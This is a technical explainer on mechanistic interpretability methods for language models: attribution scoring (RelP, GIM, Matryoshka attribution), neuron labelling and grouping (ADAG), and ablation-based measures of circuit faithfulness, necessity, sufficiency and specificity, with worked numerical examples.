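Freezing the normalisation factor is probably less of a problem for neurons than for large components. Removing a large component shrinks the denominator and so amplifies everything else, an effect that RelP leaves out. But a single neuron rarely changes the size of the whole residual stream much.

Arora and colleagues use the replacement model only to choose neurons, which they then ablate in the original model, so the final test uses none of these simplifications. A bad score can put the wrong neurons in the circuit, but it can't inflate the circuit's measured faithfulness.

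### RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) replaces everything outside a circuit with counterfactual values and measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains. A result of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark scores in the previous section were circuit-model distances (CMD), the average gap between the result and 1 across circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average result across circuit sizes. Under MIB's scoring, a higher CPR is better.

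Arora and colleagues report these CMD scores for Llama 3.1, where "EAP" is edge attribution patching with counterfactual ablation:

| Task | RelP | EAP | EAP with IG-inputs | EAP with IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
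| Science questions, hard | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

This table shows RelP level with plain EAP, although they describe it as the best-performing method on the benchmark. RelP ties for the best score on two tasks, has the best score alone on one, and is beaten on two. They tried RelP in both plain EAP and the IG-inputs version and reported the better variant, which slightly favours RelP. As with the earlier benchmark scores, the units are attention heads and whole MLPs, not neurons.

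RelP does worse in a later comparison. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran many scoring methods on the same benchmark, but scored components rather than the connections between them. They report CPR averaged over 12 combinations of task and model, where a random ranking gets about 0.25.

| Method | How the backward pass treats attention | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
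| Attribution patching | Ordinary gradient | 0.46 |
| RelP | Weights frozen | 0.72 |
| RelP without the attention rule | Ordinary gradient | 0.85 |
| IG-inputs, ten steps | Ordinary gradient, averaged | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | Gradient halved at each product | 1.32 |

AttnLRP, another variant of LRP, differs from RelP mainly in how it handles attention. Attention multiplies queries by keys to determine the attention weights, then multiplies those weights by values. AttnLRP lets the gradient through both products and applies the half rule to each.

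The indirect-object task suggests that freezing attention is a large part of RelP's problem. In GPT-2, RelP scored 0.25, no better than chance, and unfreezing the attention weights raised this to 1.41. This fits the high GPT-2 correlations that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found with the weights unfrozen. But in Llama, unfreezing them lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41, while AttnLRP reached 1.88. Letting the gradient through the attention weights seems to help reliably only if the backward pass also corrects for the products.

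### Correcting the gradient through attention

Edin, Christensen and colleagues found another reason why gradients through attention can be misleading (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025). Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two positions with identical value vectors, and almost none on a third position with a different one. Removing the attention score (the softmax input) for either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, and the output stays the same. Removing both scores changes the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The two positions are redundant in the same way as the pair of neurons discussed earlier, but within a single softmax.

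The gradient shows why. Write s for the attention weights and g for the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score at position j is

sⱼ × Σ sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

If every position with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences are zero wherever sₖ is large. The remaining differences are multiplied by tiny weights, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per input, depending on the model and dataset.

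Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) recomputes the softmax for the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which means dividing the attention scores by 2 first. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values count for more. For example, with attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and g equal to 1, 1 and 0, the third position has a weight of 0.009 at the normal temperature, and the gradient for the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the third weight is 0.063 and the gradient is about 0.015, more than three times as large.

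GIM also freezes the normalisation factor, and it halves the gradient at the two attention products and the gated MLP product to correct the same double-counting as RelP's half rule.

Edin and colleagues point out that halving is too crude for a single component. It is right when the component affects both factors equally. But if a neuron's output vector changes only the key, its effect isn't double-counted, so halving makes the score too small by a factor of two. The same applies to RelP when a neuron affects only the gate of a later neuron.

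Scoring connections with GIM gave an average CPR of 2.13 on the benchmark, compared with 1.56 for IG-inputs and 0.93 for plain EAP. On CMD, GIM was about level with IG-inputs. The researchers suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which their CMD calculation wouldn't reflect because it ignores the signs of the scores.

The higher temperature seems to contribute less than the other changes. In a related test, Edin and colleagues used GIM to score input tokens and measured how much the output fell when they removed the highest-scoring ones. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the average drop was 0.59 with the full method, 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without frozen normalisation and 0.09 without halving. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found an average CPR of 1.31 for GIM and 1.32 for AttnLRP, which doesn't change the temperature.

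### Learning the ranking by gradient descent

Matryoshka attribution drops the idea of calculating each score from a formula. It learns the scores by training them to produce good circuits. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random circuit size k.
2. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, by adding the same constant to every score and applying σ.
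3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its own value and its counterfactual value. A mask value of 1 keeps its own value, and 0 replaces it completely.
4. Use the gradient of the logit difference to adjust the scores.

For example, if four components have scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and k = 2, the constant is zero and the mask values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. A smaller k lowers all four values but keeps them in the same order. The method therefore learns a single ranking, in which each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones.

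At the first step all the scores are equal, so all the components move together between their counterfactual and original values. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected first update is a form of IG that gives more weight to the middle of the path. Later steps take gradients while the components with low current scores are mostly replaced, so the method can respond to how components interact. The average CPR was 1.33 without training, about the same as ordinary IG, and rose to 2.06 with 500 training steps and 2.30 with 5,000. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, the version that scores connections averages 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

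A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the right answer over the wrong one by more than five times as much as the full model does. They can do this by leaving out components that lower the logit difference, so these numbers don't mean that the circuits are several times more faithful. Someone who wants to know how the model normally works would want a CPR close to 1. Matryoshka attribution should do well on CPR because it trains on almost exactly this quantity.

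Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise some of these problems and propose another measure, compactness. It tracks how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, and gives small circuits more weight than CPR does. Matryoshka attribution loses most of its lead over IG on this measure, scoring about 0.48 against 0.47 for ten-step IG, 0.43 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for RelP.

They also tested single MLP neurons in Llama, counting each token position separately. Matryoshka attribution again had the highest CPR, but it needed some tuning to get good results. With the Adam optimiser's default settings, it fell behind IG on compactness. Adam rescales each score's updates, which at those settings removes most of the information about the size of each neuron's gradient. The neuron tests didn't include RelP, so its poor results for heads and whole MLPs may not apply to neurons.

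Matryoshka attribution learns one ranking for a whole dataset, which took 5,000 training steps per task in the neuron experiments. RelP can score every neuron on a single prompt with one forward and one backward pass, so it is practical for tracing how a model answers a particular question.

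## From a ranking of neurons to a circuit

Once every neuron has a score, someone still has to decide how many of the highest-scoring neurons to keep, which connections to draw between them and what to call them. Several of these decisions depend on a researcher's judgement.

### One list for a task, or one for each prompt

For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues average each neuron's score over the 300 training pairs, keep the k highest-scoring neurons and test them on 40 other pairs. They try many values of k, so they don't have to pick a cutoff. Averaging works because all sentences of one type have the same layout, with the subject always at the same position.

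For questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they build a separate circuit for each prompt. The metric m is the sum of the five highest logits, the baseline is zero, and a neuron stays in the circuit if

RelP score ≥ 0.005 × m

For example, if the five logits add up to 100, the cutoff is 0.5. As written, the formula keeps only positive scores, but the published circuits also contain neurons with negative scores, so the researchers presumably compare absolute values. On the Dallas prompt, 257 neurons passed the cutoff.

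Averaging scores over a dataset finds different kinds of neurons from scoring a single prompt. Suppose a neuron that responds to Texas scores 2 per cent of the metric on the Dallas prompt and zero on the other 49 questions in the dataset. Its average is 0.04 per cent, so it would probably be left off a list ranked by average score, even if the model needs it to answer the Dallas question. An averaged list mostly contains neurons that matter in the same way across many sentences, such as those that carry grammatical number. A circuit for one prompt also includes neurons for that prompt's particular content, but it doesn't show whether they matter on other prompts.

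The choice of metric also affects which neurons are included. A neuron that adds 0.2 to every logit adds 1.0 to the sum of five logits, which is above a cutoff of 0.5, but it adds nothing to the difference between two logits.

It's also hard to interpret 0.005 as a share of the answer. If 257 neurons each score at least 0.5 per cent of the metric, the absolute values of their scores add up to at least 128.5 per cent of it. Scores from different layers overlap, because when an early neuron acts through a later one, both get credit for the same effect. The cutoff is a practical choice, and a lower one would give a larger circuit.

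### Twelve neurons removed by hand

Twelve neurons appeared in these circuits in every dataset and at many token positions. Each is in a different layer, from L2/N4786 to L23/N306. Arora and colleagues excluded them by hand, reasoning that neurons that are always active don't seem to provide useful information about a specific task.

The always-active neurons probably appeared partly because the baseline was zero. A counterfactual baseline would have removed any neuron that was equally active on both prompts. Leaving out the always-active neurons makes the graphs easier to read, but the model may still depend on them. They could also carry information by being more active on some prompts than on others.

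### Edge weights and attribution flow

An edge weight estimates how much of one neuron's activation came from an earlier neuron. With a zero baseline, it is

edge weight = source activation × gradient of the target activation with respect to the source activation

where the gradient again comes from RelP's linearised model. Arora and colleagues convert this into units of the metric, which they call attribution flow:

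flow = (edge weight / target activation) × target's attribution score

The fraction is the source's share of the target's activation. Multiplying it by the target's score gives the part of the metric attributed to this edge.

Take three neurons, A, B and C, in successive layers, and suppose the linearised model gives

B = A + 1

C = 0.5 × A + B

with C adding 2 × C to the metric. If A is 2, then B is 3 and C is 4, and the attribution scores are 6 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C.

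| Edge | Edge weight | Share of target's activation | Target's score | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 2 | 2/3 | 6 | 4 |
| B → C | 3 | 3/4 | 8 | 6 |
| A → C | 1 | 1/4 | 8 | 2 |

The flows out of A are 4 and 2, which add up to A's score of 6.

Dividing by the target's activation also gives the flow the right sign when that activation is negative. If C's activation were −4 and its score were still 8, an edge weight of −1 from A would give a flow of +2. The flow would be positive because A would be making C more negative, and a negative C would support the answer.

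### Direct and total effects

The weight of 1 for A → C covers only A's direct effect on C. A also affects C through B, so its total effect is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3. To calculate the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP between the two neurons, which leaves only the routes through the residual stream and attention. Letting the gradient through those MLPs gives the total effect.

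A graph with total effects on its edges would count some routes twice. The edge A → C would have a flow of 6, which already includes the route through B. Adding the flow of 4 from A to B would count that route again and give 10, although A's score is only 6.

Arora and colleagues compared the two versions on subject-verb agreement. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, calculated the flow for each possible edge and kept the largest flows by absolute size. They dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. With direct effects and about 100,000 edges, the circuit had a faithfulness of over 80 per cent, meaning that this share of the behaviour remained when everything outside the circuit was ablated. Direct effects gave a better trade-off between size and performance than total effects or ten-step IG-inputs.

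The paper describes 100,000 edges as 10 per cent of the candidates, but by its own count of up to 500,000 candidates, the share is at least 20 per cent. Influence can run only one way between two neurons, so 1,000 neurons have at most 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible edges. The 10 per cent figure would be right for a million candidates, which is roughly what you get by counting each pair in both directions.

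Either count gives about 100 outgoing edges per neuron, far too many to read as a diagram. The experiment is also weak evidence for any particular edge, because the ablation described in the paper overwrites neurons, not connections. A neuron that stays in the circuit can still affect every later neuron, even where the researchers have deleted the edge between them.

### What a neuron's label describes

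A reader can't interpret a list like L19/N12056-, L17/N4140+ without descriptions of the neurons. The usual method for producing these descriptions comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One language model, the explainer, writes a description of a neuron based on texts that activate it. Another, the simulator, uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations. OpenAI found that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly.

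Choi and colleagues trained their own explainer and simulator for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the best of 20 candidate descriptions. These descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

Simulator scores have a known bias towards overly broad descriptions. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the description "the word stop" would mark every "stop", including the wrong ones, and could still achieve a high correlation. *NeuronScope* (2026) also criticises forcing a single description on each neuron, which produces vague generalisations.

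The agreement circuit contains several labels like this. The label for L17/N4140+ begins "words indicating qualities or categories", but when Arora and colleagues read the neuron's top examples, they found plural nouns in several languages. The label for L19/N12056-, the plural-subject neuron, mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts". A search of the labels for "plural" could easily miss both neurons.

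Even an accurate label describes only what triggers a neuron, not what the neuron contributes to an answer. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. L21/N10677- had a higher score on a random problem whose sum ended in 1 than on a random problem with any other ending 99.9 per cent of the time (chance would be 50 per cent). Its label, which is about the conjunction "and" before lists, gives no hint of this. L28/N10436- separated sums ending in 7 from the rest almost as well. Its label mentions years in texts about US presidents, which is at least a hint, since the example years in the label end in 7.

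### Sorting neurons into groups by hand

Even with labels, 257 neurons are too many to follow individually. Arora and colleagues chose 23 neurons in the Dallas circuit with descriptions that seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those Anthropic researchers had found for the same question in a different model.

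The Anthropic researchers had used the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). That method also builds a graph for each prompt, but it replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret.

Arora and colleagues call the match striking, given the different model and units. But they already knew which groups to look for, and they set aside 91 per cent of the neurons. The sorting shows that the circuit contains neurons with suitable labels. Steering experiments are needed to test whether those neurons do what their group names suggest.

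### ADAG: grouping neurons by what they respond to and promote

ADAG automates the grouping and the labelling. Researchers usually look at the tokens where a neuron is most active and the next tokens its output vector directly promotes. Arora and colleagues developed ADAG partly because this evidence is too local. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons in early layers also often act on later positions. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position than the position where the model predicted that token.

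ADAG therefore gives each neuron two profiles on each prompt. The input profile lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile lists how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each leading candidate. To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity between their input profiles and between their output profiles, sets any negative similarity to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, their ordinary mean is 0.5 but their harmonic mean is only 0.18. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on "Austin" therefore don't count as similar.

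ADAG averages these similarities over prompts, then divides the neurons into groups using spectral clustering, a standard method. With 64 groups for the state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23 per cent for three simpler methods. The groups still overlap a lot, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where high scores mean well-separated groups. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for capitals, 20 for a set of medical prompts and 256 for addition.

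A language model, the explainer, then writes separate descriptions of each group's input and output profiles, and a simulator scores them. On eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas prompt, the explainer's descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's scored 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison somewhat favours the explainer, because each of its descriptions was the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same score.

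On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Setting the group "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7 per cent, while zeroing "not[southern capitals]", a group that suppresses southern capitals as answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent. Of the 25 groups that Arora and colleagues list for this prompt, 22, including "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo", changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points when zeroed.

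They also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give harmful advice about leftover pills. Without steering, 28 per cent of its answers were harmful. The table shows what happened when they multiplied each group's activations by 0 or 2:

| Group's label | Neurons | Harmful answers at 0× | Harmful answers at 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
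| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The effects of "pills safety redirect" fit its name, although zeroing it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent. Two other labels seem backwards. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, the opposite of what their names imply. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, so a ten-point difference could be chance, but these differences are much larger. ADAG can evidently find groups that affect the answers even when it describes their effects incorrectly.

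In the addition experiment, the model was asked for 18 + 24, and neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed its answer. ADAG also worked on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, and the capitals circuit looked cleaner there. Zeroing a group in that circuit labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" to 1 per cent, so the label was too narrow.

### Leaving the grouping to a language model

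A simpler approach is to have a language model sort the descriptions, as Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours, while their method costs about five cents for a small graph. They mainly applied it to transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but also tried it on MLP neurons traced with ADAG.

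On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the language model produced a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Zeroing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely. But the model also receives the prompt and the three most probable next tokens. Given "Dallas" and "Austin", it could produce a Texas group from those words alone. Patel and colleagues instruct it to take names only from the feature descriptions, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

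Their instructions also determine much of the finished graph in advance. The language model must highlight the prompt's main meaning, drop groups with no clear connection to the reasoning, and normally leave out features for grammar or punctuation. It ignores each feature's layer and position and all the attribution flows. On arithmetic, the resulting labels were too coarse to show the internal structure that researchers already knew about.

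## Testing a neuron set by ablation

A ranking, a cutoff and labels give a hypothesis about which set of neurons produces a behaviour. Ablation tests this hypothesis by overwriting activations in the original model. Researchers can ablate everything outside the set and check whether the behaviour remains, or ablate the set itself and check whether the behaviour disappears.

### Faithfulness and completeness

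Arora and colleagues run both tests on their agreement circuits. They ablate a neuron by setting it to its average activation over a dataset, and the metric is again the logit difference. Write m(all) for the metric in the full model, m(none) for the metric when they ablate every neuron, m(circuit) when only the circuit keeps its normal activations, and m(rest) when only the other neurons do. Then

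faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Suppose the full model's metric is 4.0 and ablating every neuron leaves 0.5. If the circuit alone yields 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If ablating the circuit leaves 1.2, its completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. Despite the name, lower completeness scores are better, and a score of 0 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every neuron.

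The attention heads keep running during the ablation, so a faithfulness of 1 means only that the circuit gives the same result on this metric as the full set of MLP neurons.

The two scores add up to 1 in this example, but they don't have to. If the circuit contains one neuron of a redundant pair and leaves out the other, the circuit and the remaining neurons each work alone, so both scores are 1. If the answer needs both neurons, both scores are 0. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, found something like the first case with attention heads. One set of heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 70 per cent of the full model's accuracy by itself, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about 6 per cent.

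### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, study agreement with a different pair of measures. Their metric G is the log probability of "is" minus that of "are". It should be positive on a base sentence such as "The key to the cabinet" and negative on the source sentence, "The keys to the cabinet". They define

necessity = (G(base) − G(base, circuit set to its average)) / G(base)

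sufficiency = (G(base) − G(base, circuit set to its source values)) / (G(base) − G(source))

Suppose G is 4.0 on the base sentence and −4.0 on the source sentence. If replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowers G to 1.2, necessity is 2.8 / 4.0 = 0.7. If swapping in the values from "The keys to the cabinet" lowers G to −2.0, sufficiency is 6.0 / 8.0 = 0.75.

Necessity is nearly the same as one minus completeness, except that necessity uses zero as the lowest expected value, while completeness uses the value that remains after ablating every neuron. With the earlier numbers, necessity is 0.7 and one minus completeness would be 0.8.

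Sufficiency differs more from faithfulness. When we ablate every neuron outside the circuit, those neurons carry no information about the subject's number and stay fixed whatever the circuit does. When we swap the circuit's values, the other neurons are still computed normally. Some of them still carry the singular from the base sentence, which counteracts the swap. Others are downstream of the circuit, so their activations change with the swapped values and help carry the plural to the output.

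Suppose neuron A detects a plural subject, neuron B responds to A and determines the verb, and the proposed circuit contains only A. Swapping A's value changes B, which changes the verb, so sufficiency is 1. Ablating everything outside the circuit fixes B at its average, so A's signal never reaches the output and faithfulness is 0. A set with high sufficiency can therefore control the behaviour but may leave out most of the steps.

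Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because the complement of a circuit is hard to define, especially when testing a single component. When they count the neurons needed for agreement, they report the smallest top-ranked set whose necessity and sufficiency both reach 50 per cent. This threshold is fairly low, since a set can meet it while much of the effect runs through other neurons.

### A six-neuron example

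Other researchers use the same words for different tests. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) call a group sufficient if the prediction survives when they zero the other neurons in the same layers, a test closer to faithfulness. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that often had high attribution scores together, then tested them at the last token position of new prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation, rather than a logit difference. The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it accounts for every possible next token.

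One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The group of six | 4.99 |
| All except four always-active neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the group and the four always-active neurons | 0.053 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, so a tiny fraction of them almost reproduces the prediction. The middle row is an important control because any six neurons would have passed the last test if ablating the layers had barely changed the prediction. Shilov and colleagues count a group as explaining a prompt only if the divergence is at least 0.7 in the first two tests and at most 0.2 in the third.

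Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly all the other neurons in their layers. This suggests that some of those other neurons promote different words, and that the six normally outweigh them.

The result is narrower than a high faithfulness score for the whole model, because the other 26 layers run normally. The researchers also kept ten neurons rather than six. One of the four always-active neurons is L2/N4786, which Arora and colleagues removed from their circuits by hand. Removing a single neuron made almost no difference, so the group can be necessary even if no one member is.

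On ordinary text, groups of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The other prompts may also have such groups that the search missed.

### What each kind of ablation removes

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.2 on sentences with plural subjects and 2.8 on sentences with singular ones, and that a dataset contains equal numbers of each. These are the ways to ablate it on a plural sentence:

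| Ablation | New activation | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes everything the neuron contributes |
| Mean | 3.0 | Removes whatever varies across the dataset |
| Resample | 2.8 or 3.2, at random | Replaces it with information from another input |
| Counterfactual | 2.8 | Replaces plural with singular |
| Optimal | A constant found by training | Removes whatever varies, with as little disruption as possible |

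Zero ablation changes this activation by 3.2, while mean ablation changes it by 0.2. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes zero ablation as removing both an activation's average and its deviation from that average, and mean ablation as removing only the deviation. Later layers may rely on the average, so the damage from zero ablation may be unrelated to grammatical number.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when the average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method across many grammatical tasks. The correlation between the two losses was at least 0.988 in five models with average activations very close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero.

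Mean ablation also depends on the dataset. If every sentence in it must continue with a verb, the average activations still contain that information, and the test covers only the choice between verb forms. Averages over ordinary text would remove much of this shared information too. An average can also be a value that the neuron rarely or never takes on real inputs. For example, a neuron that is always either 5 or −5 could have an average of 0. Replacing thousands of neurons with their averages is likely to create a combination of activations that no text would produce.

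Counterfactual values are individually realistic because they come from real inputs, but mixing them with activations from the original prompt can still produce an unusual combination. A neuron set to its value from the singular prompt also supports the wrong verb, rather than just losing its information. Patching leaves in place whatever the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that mean ablation led to much more complete circuits than this kind of patching, presumably because mean ablation leaves less shared information outside the circuit for it to rely on.

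### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, separates two ways an ablation can do damage. It can delete information the model needs, or it can "spoof" later layers by giving them misleading or inconsistent information. Li and Janson think only deletion should count towards a component's importance.

Their solution is to replace the component's value with the constant that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible to the originals, on average over the task. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean value. Because the constant is the same for every input, the replacement removes all the information the component carried about the input. They also prove that no other replacement that is independent of the input does less damage, because a random replacement does the average of the damage that its possible values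 would do, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best single value.

Li and Janson measured this difference by ablating attention heads and whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, on the task of identifying who received an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By their argument, most of the damage seen with the usual methods is therefore due to spoofing.

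The choice of ablation also changes how good a circuit looks. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one found under optimal ablation had 32 per cent less error than the best one found under counterfactual ablation, and 62 per cent less than the best one found under mean ablation.

These numbers need some caution because a large set of trained constants could supply what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a name. A low error would then partly reflect information restored by the training. The constants can't encode which of two names is correct in a given prompt, since they don't vary between prompts. The best constants also depend on which other components are ablated, so in principle each candidate circuit needs its own. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) uses less computation by learning one replacement for each component in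 advance and reusing it while searching for circuits.

### How much the scores change

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much these choices matter for published circuits. They compared seven earlier papers, no two of which used the same procedure. Their main example is a GPT-2 circuit for the object-recipient task, which earlier researchers had worked out by hand and reported to have a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

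Ablating connections instead of whole components raised this score substantially. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating components at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations scored above 100 per cent and others below zero. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent.

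The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Arora and colleagues average the metric over all prompts before dividing, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) calculates a ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0, and ablating everything gives 0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25 = 0.89. Dividing first gives ratios of 0.75 and 2.0, which average 1.38. Miller and colleagues found that a few prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such ratios could easily arise on prompts where the full model barely prefers the right answer.

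Miller and colleagues don't think any one kind of ablation is the single correct one, because they think the ablation partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer built to calculate what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. An earlier evaluation had penalised three circuit-finding methods for missing this kind of connection. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the type of ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

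A faithfulness of 0.8 in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with 0.8 in another. It is sensible to report several versions, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does by testing fixed sets of attention heads with removal and with patching in both directions. Large contrasts between tasks can remain when the ablation method changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on maths word problems by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation, while performance on general tasks fell by 1.0 per cent with both.

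### Specificity

That last comparison tests whether a set is specific to a task, which faithfulness and completeness do not measure. A set is specific if ablating it harms performance on that task but not on others. An always-active neuron might be necessary for agreement only because it is necessary for everything.

Many papers compare a circuit with random sets of the same size, which helps to rule out that ablating any set of that size would do as much damage. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, for example, mean ablation of the 1 per cent of units most closely tied to a grammatical task lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent on average, but ablating random units also lowered it by 5.82 per cent. However, this control can be easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of its random counterparts. Ablating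 neurons that are necessary for every task would also do more damage than ablating random ones, so testing the set on other tasks is a better control.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains by the brain networks thought to support them in humans. For each task, they used attribution patching on pairs of minimally different prompts to score every MLP neuron at the last token position, and kept the top 0.1 per cent. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

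They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's counterfactual prompt. For example, they could swap the values of the neurons found for addition while the model answered a question about whether an object floats. They left out tests on the task used to find the neurons, where some effect was almost guaranteed.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
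|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Averaging the six models' separate results gives 23.5 and 2.7 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

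Han and colleagues repeated the test on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with other kinds of ablation. For formal reasoning, accuracy within the domain fell by 32.9 points with counterfactual values, but only 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. Accuracy in other domains fell by less than 3 points with every method. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method, but accuracy always fell more within the domain than outside it. Using more neurons weakened this contrast. With the top 5 per cent, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points in other domains.

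The tasks in a domain also tend to share vocabulary, which alone could make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues ran the same scoring on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. The domains separated much less clearly in GPT-2, and the separation was mostly between language and everything else. They also found that the overlap between neurons matched the four domains better than the similarity between prompts did.

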